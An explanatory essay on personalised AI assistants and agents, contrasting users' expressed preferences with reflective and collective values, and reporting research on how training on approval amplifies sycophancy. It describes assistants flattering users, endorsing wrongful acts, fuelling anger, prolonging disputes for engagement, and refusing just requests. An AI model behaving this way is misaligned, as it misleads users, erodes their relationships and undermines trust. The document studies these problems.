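# Personalised AI assistants and their aggregate effects on collective and reflective values

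## What personalised assistants do and whose values they could serve

A personalised AI assistant adapts its answers and actions to one user, based on settings the user has chosen, a memory of past use, or a profile the system has inferred. Today's assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another. People ask them for recipes, computer code and advice about other people, and increasingly let them act on their behalf by sending emails, booking flights or disputing bills.

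Researchers use the word "alignment" for the fit between what an AI system does and the intentions or values it should serve. Adapting an assistant to one person does not settle whose values it should serve, because a user can want several incompatible things at once and the results also affect other people.

### How an assistant comes to fit one user

Everyone who uses a given assistant starts from the same trained model. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a preference model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. The resulting defaults apply to every user, but few people set them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) noted in *Personalisation within bounds* that five contractors supplied half the feedback data in one OpenAI project, and that about twenty workers supplied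 80% of it in an Anthropic project.

The simplest kind of personalisation is the custom instruction, a standing text that the user writes once ("keep it short", "I teach chemistry") and that the software places ahead of every conversation. Stored memory is more elaborate. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT's memory developed, begins in April 2024 with saved notes, which the system mostly wrote when a user told it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes up what looks useful without any request. The 2026 version uses that process. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. Instead of the general tourist plan it would produce without memory, ChatGPT builds the trip around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and a hotel with strong air conditioning, none of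 which the user mentioned in this request.

Stored memory overlaps with the inferred profile. OpenAI counts as preferences both explicit instructions ("don't bring up Stan again") and facts the user never stated as preferences, such as living near San Francisco, from which ChatGPT should infer that the user wants local suggestions. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes another feature that shows which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer.

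All these methods make a language model's predictions depend on the user. An ordinary model estimates p(next word | words so far), the probability of each possible next word given the text up to that point. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines personalised alignment by adding one term for the user, which gives p(next word | words so far, this user). Two people can then type the same question and get different answers. The user term may be just extra text in front of the question, or it may come from training on one person's feedback.

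Where the information comes from matters more for the argument. A person who writes an instruction has at least had to think about what to ask for, but a system can infer a preference from someone's habits without that step. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalisation, particularly from implicit signals, leads to outcomes the user would endorse on reflection.

### From answering to acting

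OpenAI says its memory system has to work for hundreds of millions of users over several years. When it updated ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it offered enhanced personalisation to some paying subscribers first, with free users to follow. Axios noted in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) that the changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT and its access to their lives.

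The larger change is from chatbots to agents. While a chatbot helps someone word an email, an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Several companies released personal agents in autumn 2026, including Meta, which launched Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can fill out forms, make purchases and negotiate for its user. It keeps working after the user closes the app, but asks for permission before sensitive steps such as sending an email. It can also make suggestions unprompted and act on details the user mentioned only once.

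OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents it calls dots. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch page, promises that a dot will come to fit its user's preferences, way of thinking and standards of work. The start-up Instinct has a messaging agent for personal use. Muse is free for most purposes, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), citing the newsletter Platformer, reports that dots were initially available only to paying customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at the launch to expect a version for billions of people someday.

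The ambition behind these products predates them. Writing as OpenAI's applications chief, Simo complained in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that most agents still need to be told what to do, and said the real breakthrough would come when an assistant understands a person's goals and helps without waiting for a prompt. Such an assistant needs a working theory of what its user wants, which can mean more than one thing.

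### One request and three things to serve

Suppose a woman writes to her assistant that her neighbour has started his table saw at eight on a Sunday morning for the third week in a row. She wants it to draft a message that will make him stop, and she would also like to hear that she is in the right.

Her *expressed preference* is what she shows at the time by a request, a choice, a rating or continued use. Here it is the wish to be proved right, and she may well give a cutting draft from the assistant a thumbs-up. Her *reflective value* is what she would stand by after informed thought, including her wishes about her own wants. After a night's sleep, and after hearing that he works the other six days and thought eight o'clock was late enough, she might want above all to have been fair to him. She might also wish she were slower to anger. The peace of the street is a *collective value*, a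 good that people hold or produce together, and it need not equal the sum of what each of them privately wants. Every household might enjoy winning its own quarrel and still prefer a street where neighbours sort out noise by talking to each other.

Often the three coincide. If the neighbour has laughed off two polite requests, a firm letter may be what she wants, what she would still defend a month later, and what the rest of the street has been hoping for. Reflection does not always make people milder, and she might decide that she has put up with the saw for too long. But the assistant has only her side of the story, and one angry message makes it hard to tell whether the three coincide here. An assistant that habitually affirms its user (known as sycophancy) will support her in either case.

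The stakes are higher when an assistant can act as well as draft a letter for her to send. An agent could send the letter itself, or lodge a noise complaint with the local council, once she taps "approve", and the neighbour may have an agent too. Requiring her approval protects her from actions she does not want, but much less from actions she wants at a quarter past eight on Sunday and regrets by lunchtime, because the approval is itself an expressed preference.

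### Four parties

So far the case has a user, an assistant and a street. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long report written mostly at Google DeepMind, add the company that built the assistant. They argue that alignment is a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. Developers usually do want to please users, but a corporation also has commercial aims and a state has national ones, and these pull on the design independently. An assistant is misaligned, on this account, when it *disproportionately* favours one party at the expense of another. Gabriel and colleagues list six such failures, and then two more in which somebody loses and nobody gains. Applied to the table saw, they might look like this:

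| Who gains | Who loses | In the neighbour dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | The assistant steers her towards grievances that are easy for it to satisfy |
| Assistant | Society | The same steering leads her to spread a false accusation along the street |
| User | Society | Her letter wins by intimidating a neighbour who has no such help |
| Developer | User | The assistant draws the quarrel out, because she opens the app more often while it lasts |
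| Developer | Society | The company profits from many such quarrels and the streets bear the cost |
| Society | User | The assistant refuses to help with any complaint, however just, to keep the peace |
| Nobody | User | An error in the stored memory puts the wrong neighbour's name in the letter |
| Nobody | Society | The assistant writes weaker letters for people who use a minority dialect |

The sixth row is easy to overlook in a discussion of social harm. An assistant that always put the street's interests ahead of the woman's would also be misaligned, and she would have good reason to stop using it. Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to be loyal to their users, "but not too loyal". They do not count it as a moral failure when the user gains at the developer's expense. For example, strong privacy protection might deprive a company of valuable data, which could make the product fail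 commercially without making it any less aligned.

Almost everything in this scheme depends on the word "disproportionately", but the scheme does not say how to measure it. Gabriel and colleagues propose that the principles for settling how much each party may claim should come from fair public deliberation. That is reasonable, but it gives an engineer little to build on this year. "Society" is also a broad category that includes both the man with the saw, who has a personal claim to fair treatment, and the street, whose peace belongs to no one in particular. An assistant could be scrupulously fair to him and still help turn the street into a place where neighbours communicate only through drafted letters.

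Gabriel and colleagues consider an assistant aligned with its user when it benefits the user, when asked to, and in the way the user expects. The conditions about asking and expecting protect the user's autonomy. If an assistant softened a user's letter without telling her because it thought her better self would want that, it might do her good, but it would also take the decision away from her. This is a serious objection to any simple instruction to "serve reflective values". Yet the condition about asking fits the agents of 2026 rather badly, since their makers advertise unprompted help. A user might give general consent in advance, but it would be hard to infer from that what she expects on a particular occasion.

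### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk and colleagues argue convincingly that a developer who responds to these risks by giving everyone the same assistant is not giving them a neutral one. A shared assistant carries the preferences of a small group of raters who follow guidelines written by a few developers. They cite WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that used mainly Western and American reference points when asked what a wedding looks like. Hundreds of millions of users disagree about manners, politics and religion, so no single set of defaults can suit them all, and the people the defaults suit least have had the least say in setting them.

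Kirk and colleagues expect personalisation to save people effort and make answers more useful, for instance when a tutoring system takes account of what a pupil already knows. It could serve speakers of dialects that current models handle poorly, and people with disabilities that affect how they communicate. It could also give users more say over a technology whose values would otherwise be chosen for them. These benefits are substantial, and several are collective. The same paper also describes risks, including dependency, profiling, loss of privacy, the reinforcement of a user's existing biases and, across a population, polarisation. The benefits and risks often have the same source, since people may come to rely too much on an assistant because it is useful.

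Their proposal is to allow personalisation inside limits, in three tiers:

- Law sets the outer limit. No user may tailor a model to produce child abuse material or incitement to genocide.
- Providers then set their own limits on lawful but contentious behaviour. One company might permit a model with far-right or far-left leanings while another allows only centrist ones.
- Users choose freely within what remains, such as the style and reading level of answers or what the system retains about them.

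A lower tier cannot override a higher one. Gabriel and colleagues quote Altman in favour of a similar arrangement, in which society sets broad limits and users choose within them.

This works well for outputs that are bad in themselves, where someone can tell from a single answer that no assistant should have produced it. But the letter about the saw breaks no law, and it is hard to imagine a provider forbidding it, so it falls in the third tier, where the woman's choice is final. That tier does not distinguish what she wants on Sunday morning from what she would stand by later, and it does not account for the interests of others on the street. A provider could step in at the second tier, but Kirk and colleagues list profit among the motives that shape a provider's rules, and the provider is one of the parties whose interests are in question.

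One such letter hardly matters. The concern is *aggregate effects*, which are changes in a population that come from many people using assistants and may not show in any single conversation. *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024), a short summary of the longer report, gives the example of thousands of assistants crashing a service by trying to book it at the same moment, though each was doing what its user asked. Kirk and colleagues expect a slower effect on beliefs, in which biases that first mislead individuals divide society once enough people share them. Both effects can occur without a malicious user or a broken assistant. When does serving each user well fail to serve the values those users would hold on reflection, or the interests of everyone together?

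## Why a person's choices and ratings can misstate what they value on reflection

A company that runs an assistant can log which answers its users accept, which they rate highly and how long they stay, but not what they would stand by after thinking it over. Although the two often agree, people also do things they would rather not have done, and a company that learns from their behaviour then misjudges what they value. This can happen even if the company only aims to make its users better off.

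### A host who means well

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example. A party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato crisps, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will put the bowl out of reach, even while finishing the last few. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without hesitation.

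Their formal model treats a person scrolling through a feed of posts or videos as two decision-makers. A long-run self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. An impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next one. The long-run self can choose whether to stay or leave only when the item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

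A visit therefore has two stages. At first the long-run self is still getting something out of the feed. Each item brings it a value of v on average and costs it W, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that the long-run self wants another, so this stage lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the long-run self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as each item happens to catch the impulsive self, which it does with probability p. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and brings the long-run self nothing. Adding the stages together gives:

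- average value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The platform observes only how long visits last, and raising either p or q makes them longer. But raising p makes visits worth less, while raising q makes them worth more as long as v exceeds W.

A user can spend more time in an app and get less value from it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each item lasts a minute and that a user opens the app for ten minutes, each worth +1 to her after allowing for what else she could have done. The company then changes the feed, and she stays for another forty minutes that she did not plan, each worth −0.1. Her time in the app has risen fivefold, but its value to her has fallen from 10 to 6. (In the formulas, v is 1.1, W is 0.1, q is 0.9, and p has gone from 0 to 40/41.)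 If the company had instead made the feed good enough for her to want all fifty minutes, the visit would have been worth 50 to her, and the log would have looked the same.

| Feed | Average minutes | Value to the long-run self |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 50 | 6 |
| As hard to put down as she will tolerate | 110 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0 (she quits) | 0 |
| Better, and no harder to put down | 50 | 50 |

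In a 110-minute visit, the hundred unplanned minutes cancel out the benefit of the ten good ones. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, when only moreishness changes, visits are longest at the setting where the user gains nothing from them. A company watching its *engagement* figures, meaning measured use such as time spent or messages sent, would see them climb steadily and then collapse as users went "cold turkey". The proof assumes that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them. A user who kept underestimating how long she would stay would keep visiting even though the visits left her worse off.

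This problem can arise without a profit motive. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users better off, and it still fails because it treats time spent as a sign of value. Someone who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed purely for users' benefit would face the same difficulty if users' clicks were their only evidence. Advertising income may well make the problem worse, but removing that income would not solve it.

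Moreishness is not always bad, since things that are hard to put down are often good. If v rises by 0.25 as p goes from 0 to 1, and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the user does best at p = 0.8. She then stays for fourteen minutes and gets 11.6 out of them, more than she got from the original ten. A rule that simply minimised time in the app would also deprive her of some of this value.

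The model fits assistants less well than feeds. A chatbot's user has to type the next message, which gives her long-run self more chances to step in, although an answer that ends with an offer ("Shall I draft a reply?") makes it easier to continue. Much of an assistant's value also arises after the conversation, when the user acts on the advice. But it is still risky to infer what users value from their behaviour. Ratings carry the same risk, because a thumbs-up is also an immediate reaction, and people can give one to a conversation that harms them.

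The model also gives no weight to the impulsive self's pleasure. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, but this assumption needs a defence.

### Wanting to want something

A later or slower preference does not obviously outrank a quick one. *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) offers a different basis for ranking them. People can have desires about which of their desires should govern what they do. A man who acts out of envy, for example, may wish that generosity had moved him instead. Frankfurt calls a person's will free when what he wants is also what he wants to want.

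Frankfurt argues that a desire does not by itself give a person a reason to act. "What it gives him is a problem," he writes, because the person must decide whether to accept the desire as his own or disown it. His example is a loving father who feels a sudden urge to kill his son. Frankfurt thinks the father has no reason at all to do it, because he never accepted the desire, whereas many philosophers would say he has a weak reason to do it and far stronger reasons not to.

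If that is right, an assistant that gave some weight to every one of its user's impulses would go wrong even if it measured them accurately. The woman who wants a letter to stop her neighbour's Sunday sawing also wants to wound him. That wish should carry no weight in the draft if she disowns her temper, but it does count as hers if she accepts her temper as part of who she is, whatever anyone else thinks of it.

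Frankfurt says that the higher-order responses in his test need not be especially thoughtful, and that people accept their own desires by default. Someone who is content to spend an evening watching silly videos has no inner conflict for an assistant to resolve, even if the evening looks unproductive from outside. Caring about something requires more, because it includes wanting to go on wanting it. A person who cares about learning the piano would regard it as a lapse if the wish faded, and might welcome a reminder on a day when she does not feel like practising.

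A second family of theories defines a person's good by *informed preference*, which is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned clearly about them. Frankfurt holds that things matter to people only because of what they care about, but he allows in a footnote that this might need widening to include what they would care about if properly acquainted with it. He also gives an example of ignorance about means. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks because the Greeks cared about their health, even though they had never heard of vitamins.

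These two tests can give different results. A smoker may know every fact about tobacco, still want a cigarette, and wish the craving would go away. His craving counts as a preference under a simple informed-preference theory but not under Frankfurt's account. A patient who wholeheartedly wants a remedy because he wrongly believes it works passes Frankfurt's test but fails the informed-preference test. A reflective value has to pass both. Nobody can fully pass the informed-preference test, because nobody has all the facts, so an assistant would have to guess what a better-informed version of its user would say.

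An account of a user's reflective values would have to start from that user. Frankfurt argues that a person who tried to set aside all their convictions and ask from a neutral position what was worth caring about could not even begin, because any answer depends on what they already care about. So a developer could not work out a user's reflective values from a general picture of a good life, even a sensible one.

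### What users say about their own use

In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its assistant, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the same people tended to feel both hope and alarm. A lawyer in Israel who saved time by having AI review contracts feared losing the ability to read them unaided. A South Korean who memorised AI's answers and got excellent grades felt the most self-reproach at that point.

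The conflict was strongest over emotional support. About 16% of those interviewed mentioned it as a benefit and 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm, and people who valued the support were three times as likely as others to fear the dependence. They worried more about the effects of getting this support than about not getting it. One user had talked to Claude while a friendship was under strain, because they felt understood, and later called this a stupid choice that had lost them the friend. In each of those conversations, the user would have appeared satisfied at the time.

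The interviewees are active users of one company's product, and the interviewer asked first for their hopes and then for anything that would go against them, which invites people to describe a tension. Anthropic replies that if the question order had produced the overlap, the overlap would have been much the same on every topic, whereas it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the baseline. That is a fair point about the pattern, but it doesn't establish how many people disown their use of AI, since someone can fear becoming dependent and still think, all things considered, that they are right to keep using it.

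### Who decides which self counts

There are good reasons to be wary of responding to this problem by building assistants that serve a person's reflective values and overrule their impulses.

Reflection can shape a person's answer as well as uncover it. If the woman with the noisy neighbour is asked whether she wants to be on good terms with him in a year's time, she may decide on a gentle note. But she may decide on a stern one, after equally honest thought, if the question is whether she is tired of letting people walk over her. An assistant that prompts reflection has to choose a question, and its choice can change what the person decides.

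People also disown their wants to look good. Someone who spends the evening watching game shows may tell an interviewer or an assistant that they wish they watched more documentaries. They may mean it, or they may like game shows, see nothing wrong with them, and be giving the answer that sounds respectable. In that case, an assistant that acted on the statement would deprive them of something they enjoy for the sake of an ideal they do not hold.

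Somebody then has to decide which wants reflect a person's true self, and observers are not good at keeping their own values out of that decision. A writer on the Experimental Philosophy Blog warns against testing theories of reflective endorsement on cases like the desire for heroin, because people who consider a desire bad tend to see it as no part of the other person's true self, whatever that person thinks of it. A developer who decides which of a user's wants are authentic is in the same position. Some users already feel overruled. In Anthropic's interviews, 11.7% of users complained that AI is too restricted, including by paternalistic filtering, while 10.8% worried that it is too agreeable.

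These objections are strong against a company that overrules its users, but they do not make behaviour a neutral measure of what users value. A company that goes by clicks and ratings is also choosing one of the user's selves over the others, the one acting at the time. The objections are much weaker when users choose to overrule themselves. A guest can ask the host beforehand to take the crisps away after one bowl, and the woman could tell her assistant, on a calm evening, to hold any angry letter until the next morning.

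Even then, someone has to decide whether she can cancel the instruction at a quarter past eight on Sunday. If she can, it is little more than a reminder, but if she can't, the assistant is enforcing one of her wishes against another, although on her own authority. A sensible default might let her cancel after a short delay, but that is also a judgement about how much weight to give each wish.

### Choices against written instructions

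Standing instructions help only if people can put what they want into words. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* with 267 US adults. Each participant first made 13 choices between two lotteries, such as one with a safe smaller prize and one with a risky larger prize. With those choices still in view and real money at stake, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the earlier choices and another the written instructions, and checked how well each predicted the new choices.

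The copy with the choices got 74% right and the copy with the instructions got 71%. Without any information about the participant, the model got 65%, so neither source added much. Two well-chosen lottery choices predicted as well as the average set of instructions. The instructions did worse partly because of how participants wrote them. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write the instructions from the participant's choices, accuracy rose to 73%, statistically no different from using the choices directly.

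Individual results varied a good deal around the averages. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. Instructions did worst for people whose choices broke the standard economic rules, for instance by preferring a sure prize to a gamble, then switching to the gamble when the chances of winning either shrank by the same factor. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the better agent, which is not reliably better than chance.

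Ellis and Huang scored both agents against further choices of the same kind, so their experiment does not support the conclusion that an assistant should watch what people do and ignore what they say. If a participant had written down how she wished she would choose, and then chose as she usually does, her instructions would have been scored as a mistake. Choices between lotteries also involve little temptation or shame. Ellis and Huang leave to future work the settings where people give in to the present moment or say what sounds good, which is where expressed preferences and reflective values are most likely to differ.

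The experiment does show that a written statement is an imperfect record of what someone wants, even when the writer has every reason to get it right. When the agent had both a person's choices and their written instructions, and the two pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Whether an assistant follows a user's instructions or her past choices may therefore depend on which company's model she uses, without anyone having asked her which she prefers.

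### Two ways to collect reflective judgements

Researchers have tried to do better than either a quick rating or a single written instruction. One approach helps people work out their view before recording it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, start from the finding that people in unfamiliar situations often construct their preferences as they go, and so cannot simply report them. Their system takes a user through a conversation:

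1. The user names a value, such as respect, and looks at a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour, saying whether each one is respectful and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others that might matter. The user accepts or rejects these, and can go back and revise earlier answers.
3. The system picks the new example it is least sure about and asks the user to judge that one as well.
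4. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge further behaviour on the user's behalf.

The result is a personal *reward model*, which rates behaviour and could be used to train an agent for one individual. In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. The personal models matched their later judgements 68% of the time, against 59% for a version without the reflective conversation. These figures allow for one answer being more common than the other. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas in which a driverless car must harm one group or another. The corresponding figures were 65% and 53%.

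Participants in the first study also differed in what they meant by "respectful". They used twelve different features to judge it, and only one pair of participants relied on exactly the same set. A small neural network trained on everyone's answers together did no better than chance. People agreed more on the car dilemmas, where a simple network trained on 30 of one person's answers reached 79% accuracy, well ahead of the reflective method, which needed only six examples. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so a current one might narrow that gap. They leave open how to combine many such personal models into one.

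A deeper problem is that some of the gain from reflection may have come from the conversation changing participants' views, and not only from the system understanding them better. Several participants said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, and everyone gave the judgements used for scoring after the conversation. Blair and colleagues regard these changes as refinement, and they may be right. But a system that made worse suggestions could also have changed people's views, and then scored well by predicting the views it had helped to create.

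The other approach asks users to reconsider a rating after later events may have given them new information. Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks for a rating after a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or a relationship. It then monitors the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. If someone has asked a chatbot about a trip and a booking confirmation arrives, BITE shows them the earlier exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently. It also asks permission before sharing any browsing history from the time in between.

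Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them again, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust ratings changed for 40 of those 71 conversations, falling for 32. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another raised his ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject.

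The study had so few participants that it demonstrates a method more than it establishes a finding about users in general. Of the five reported measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and 69% of the conversations concerned homework. The second rating also has biases. Gebreegziabher and colleagues mention hindsight, participants' wish to give answers that reflect well on them, and the effect of being asked at all. One participant said that the repeated questions had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she became more critical as a result. The measurement itself caused this change, though it may have improved her judgement.

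BITE comes closer to measuring informed preference than to answering Frankfurt's question about which wants a person accepts. It can show that advice was wrong once the facts are known, but a user may find a letter accurate, clear and relevant two days later and still wish she had not been the sort of person who sent it. A follow-up question could cover that directly, but it would need a better trigger than an email reply, because an offended neighbour may never write back.

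## How training on approval produces affirmation, and what affirmation does

Ratings that misstate what people value can do harm because developers use ratings to train assistants. A lapse of judgement that many raters share can then become the assistant's habit. One such lapse is to favour answers that tell them they are right.

### From a slight preference to a habit

A preference model turns raters' choices between pairs of answers into a score, r, for every answer. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

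P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean an even split, and a one-point lead means A wins 73% of the time. When the developer trains the assistant to score highly, a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes an assistant's tendency to agree. If the training works perfectly, the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

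Suppose, as an invented example, that a user says something false. Before this training, the assistant agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. The raters lean slightly towards agreement and choose it in 55% of comparisons. To match their choices, the preference model has to give agreement a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β):

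| Training pressure (β) | Share of replies that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

Almost half the votes went to the correction, but the most heavily trained assistant gives the correction less than one time in fifty. Training for the highest score turns a slight preference into a reason to pick the same side every time, much as a party with 55% of the vote in every district wins every seat. A developer can get a similar effect without retraining by generating several answers and sending the one with the highest score. If each answer has an even chance of agreeing with the user, agreeing answers score even slightly higher, and the answers don't otherwise differ, choosing the best of four produces agreement 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

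An assistant that usually corrects the user before training is harder to shift. If it starts out agreeing only 1% of the time, training at β = 10 raises that to 7%. Training can increase agreement even when raters strongly object to the worst agreeing answers. Suppose that for nine in ten agreeing answers, raters prefer the answer to the correction 60% of the time, but they reject the tenth 99% of the time because it encourages something dangerous. Agreeing answers then score lower on average than the correction, but training at β = 1 still raises agreement from 50% to 57%, because the assistant drops the dangerous answer and gives the others more often. The average score reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when training is very light.

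Shapira and colleagues use the same formula to derive a remedy. Whenever the user is wrong, the remedy deducts just enough from the score of an agreeing answer to stop agreement from rising. The deduction is 0.2 points in the first example. This requires software that can detect, during training, whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is mistaken. That may be feasible for trivia questions, but a quarrel between neighbours has no established correct answer to check against.

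### How much raters like agreement

The example assumes that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, but the evidence for this is weaker than people often suppose. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets of human comparisons. They used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

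The two answers often agreed with the user equally. When they differed, the figures imply that people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the public voting site Chatbot Arena. They preferred it 52% of the time in the third, Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Much of this preference was harmless because it appeared in cases where the user was right.

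The preference datasets differed most on mistaken claims about moral and personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, raters favoured the more agreeable answer over the less agreeable one by 23 percentage points. The margin was only 3 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2 points. A developer's choice of raters and of what to ask them can therefore determine whether the data reward flattery at all.

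Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems fair, but they did not train any model on the three collections, and the arithmetic above shows that a small lead can have a large effect. They also point out that data in which agreement is usually deserved could still teach a model that agreement is good in general.

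Shapira and colleagues tested preference models themselves. They used factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, and for each they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Picking the top-scoring reply made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on approval can therefore make an assistant more flattering or more truthful, depending on what users ask it.

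Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a major cause, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, as when a user taps thumbs-up in a chat app.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

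OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

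Approval then influenced the decision to release the model. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it, but a trial of this kind can't show whether they like a model for a bad reason. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released it on the strength of the users' response.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. The company made several changes at once and published no estimate of how much each contributed, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. But it does show the problem in a product that 500 million people were using every week.

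OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users more control, including a choice of personalities. More choice may not do much to reduce sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. The affirming chatbot was the one that 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to. These people were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say that it understood them best.

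### What affirmation does to the person affirmed

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI assistants affirm people and then tested the effects of that affirmation. They sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Among the replies that took a clear side, they counted how many endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

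- On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, which would put it at about 87%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Cheng and colleagues had picked only posts on which the forum's verdict was that the writer was in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design.
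- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, appears to be an average of such gaps. The rates for advice and harmful acts count only replies that clearly took a side, which leaves out most of them. A typical model gave such replies to only 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements.

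The experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which the forum had found them at fault, then read a reply that either affirmed them or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past in an eight-turn chat with an affirming or a disapproving model. The table shows how the affirmed group's average ratings differed from the other group's:

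| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants' letters to the other person showed the same effect. Three-quarters of the letters written after disapproval contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with half of those written after affirmation. Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to go back for similar advice. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less likely to apologise.

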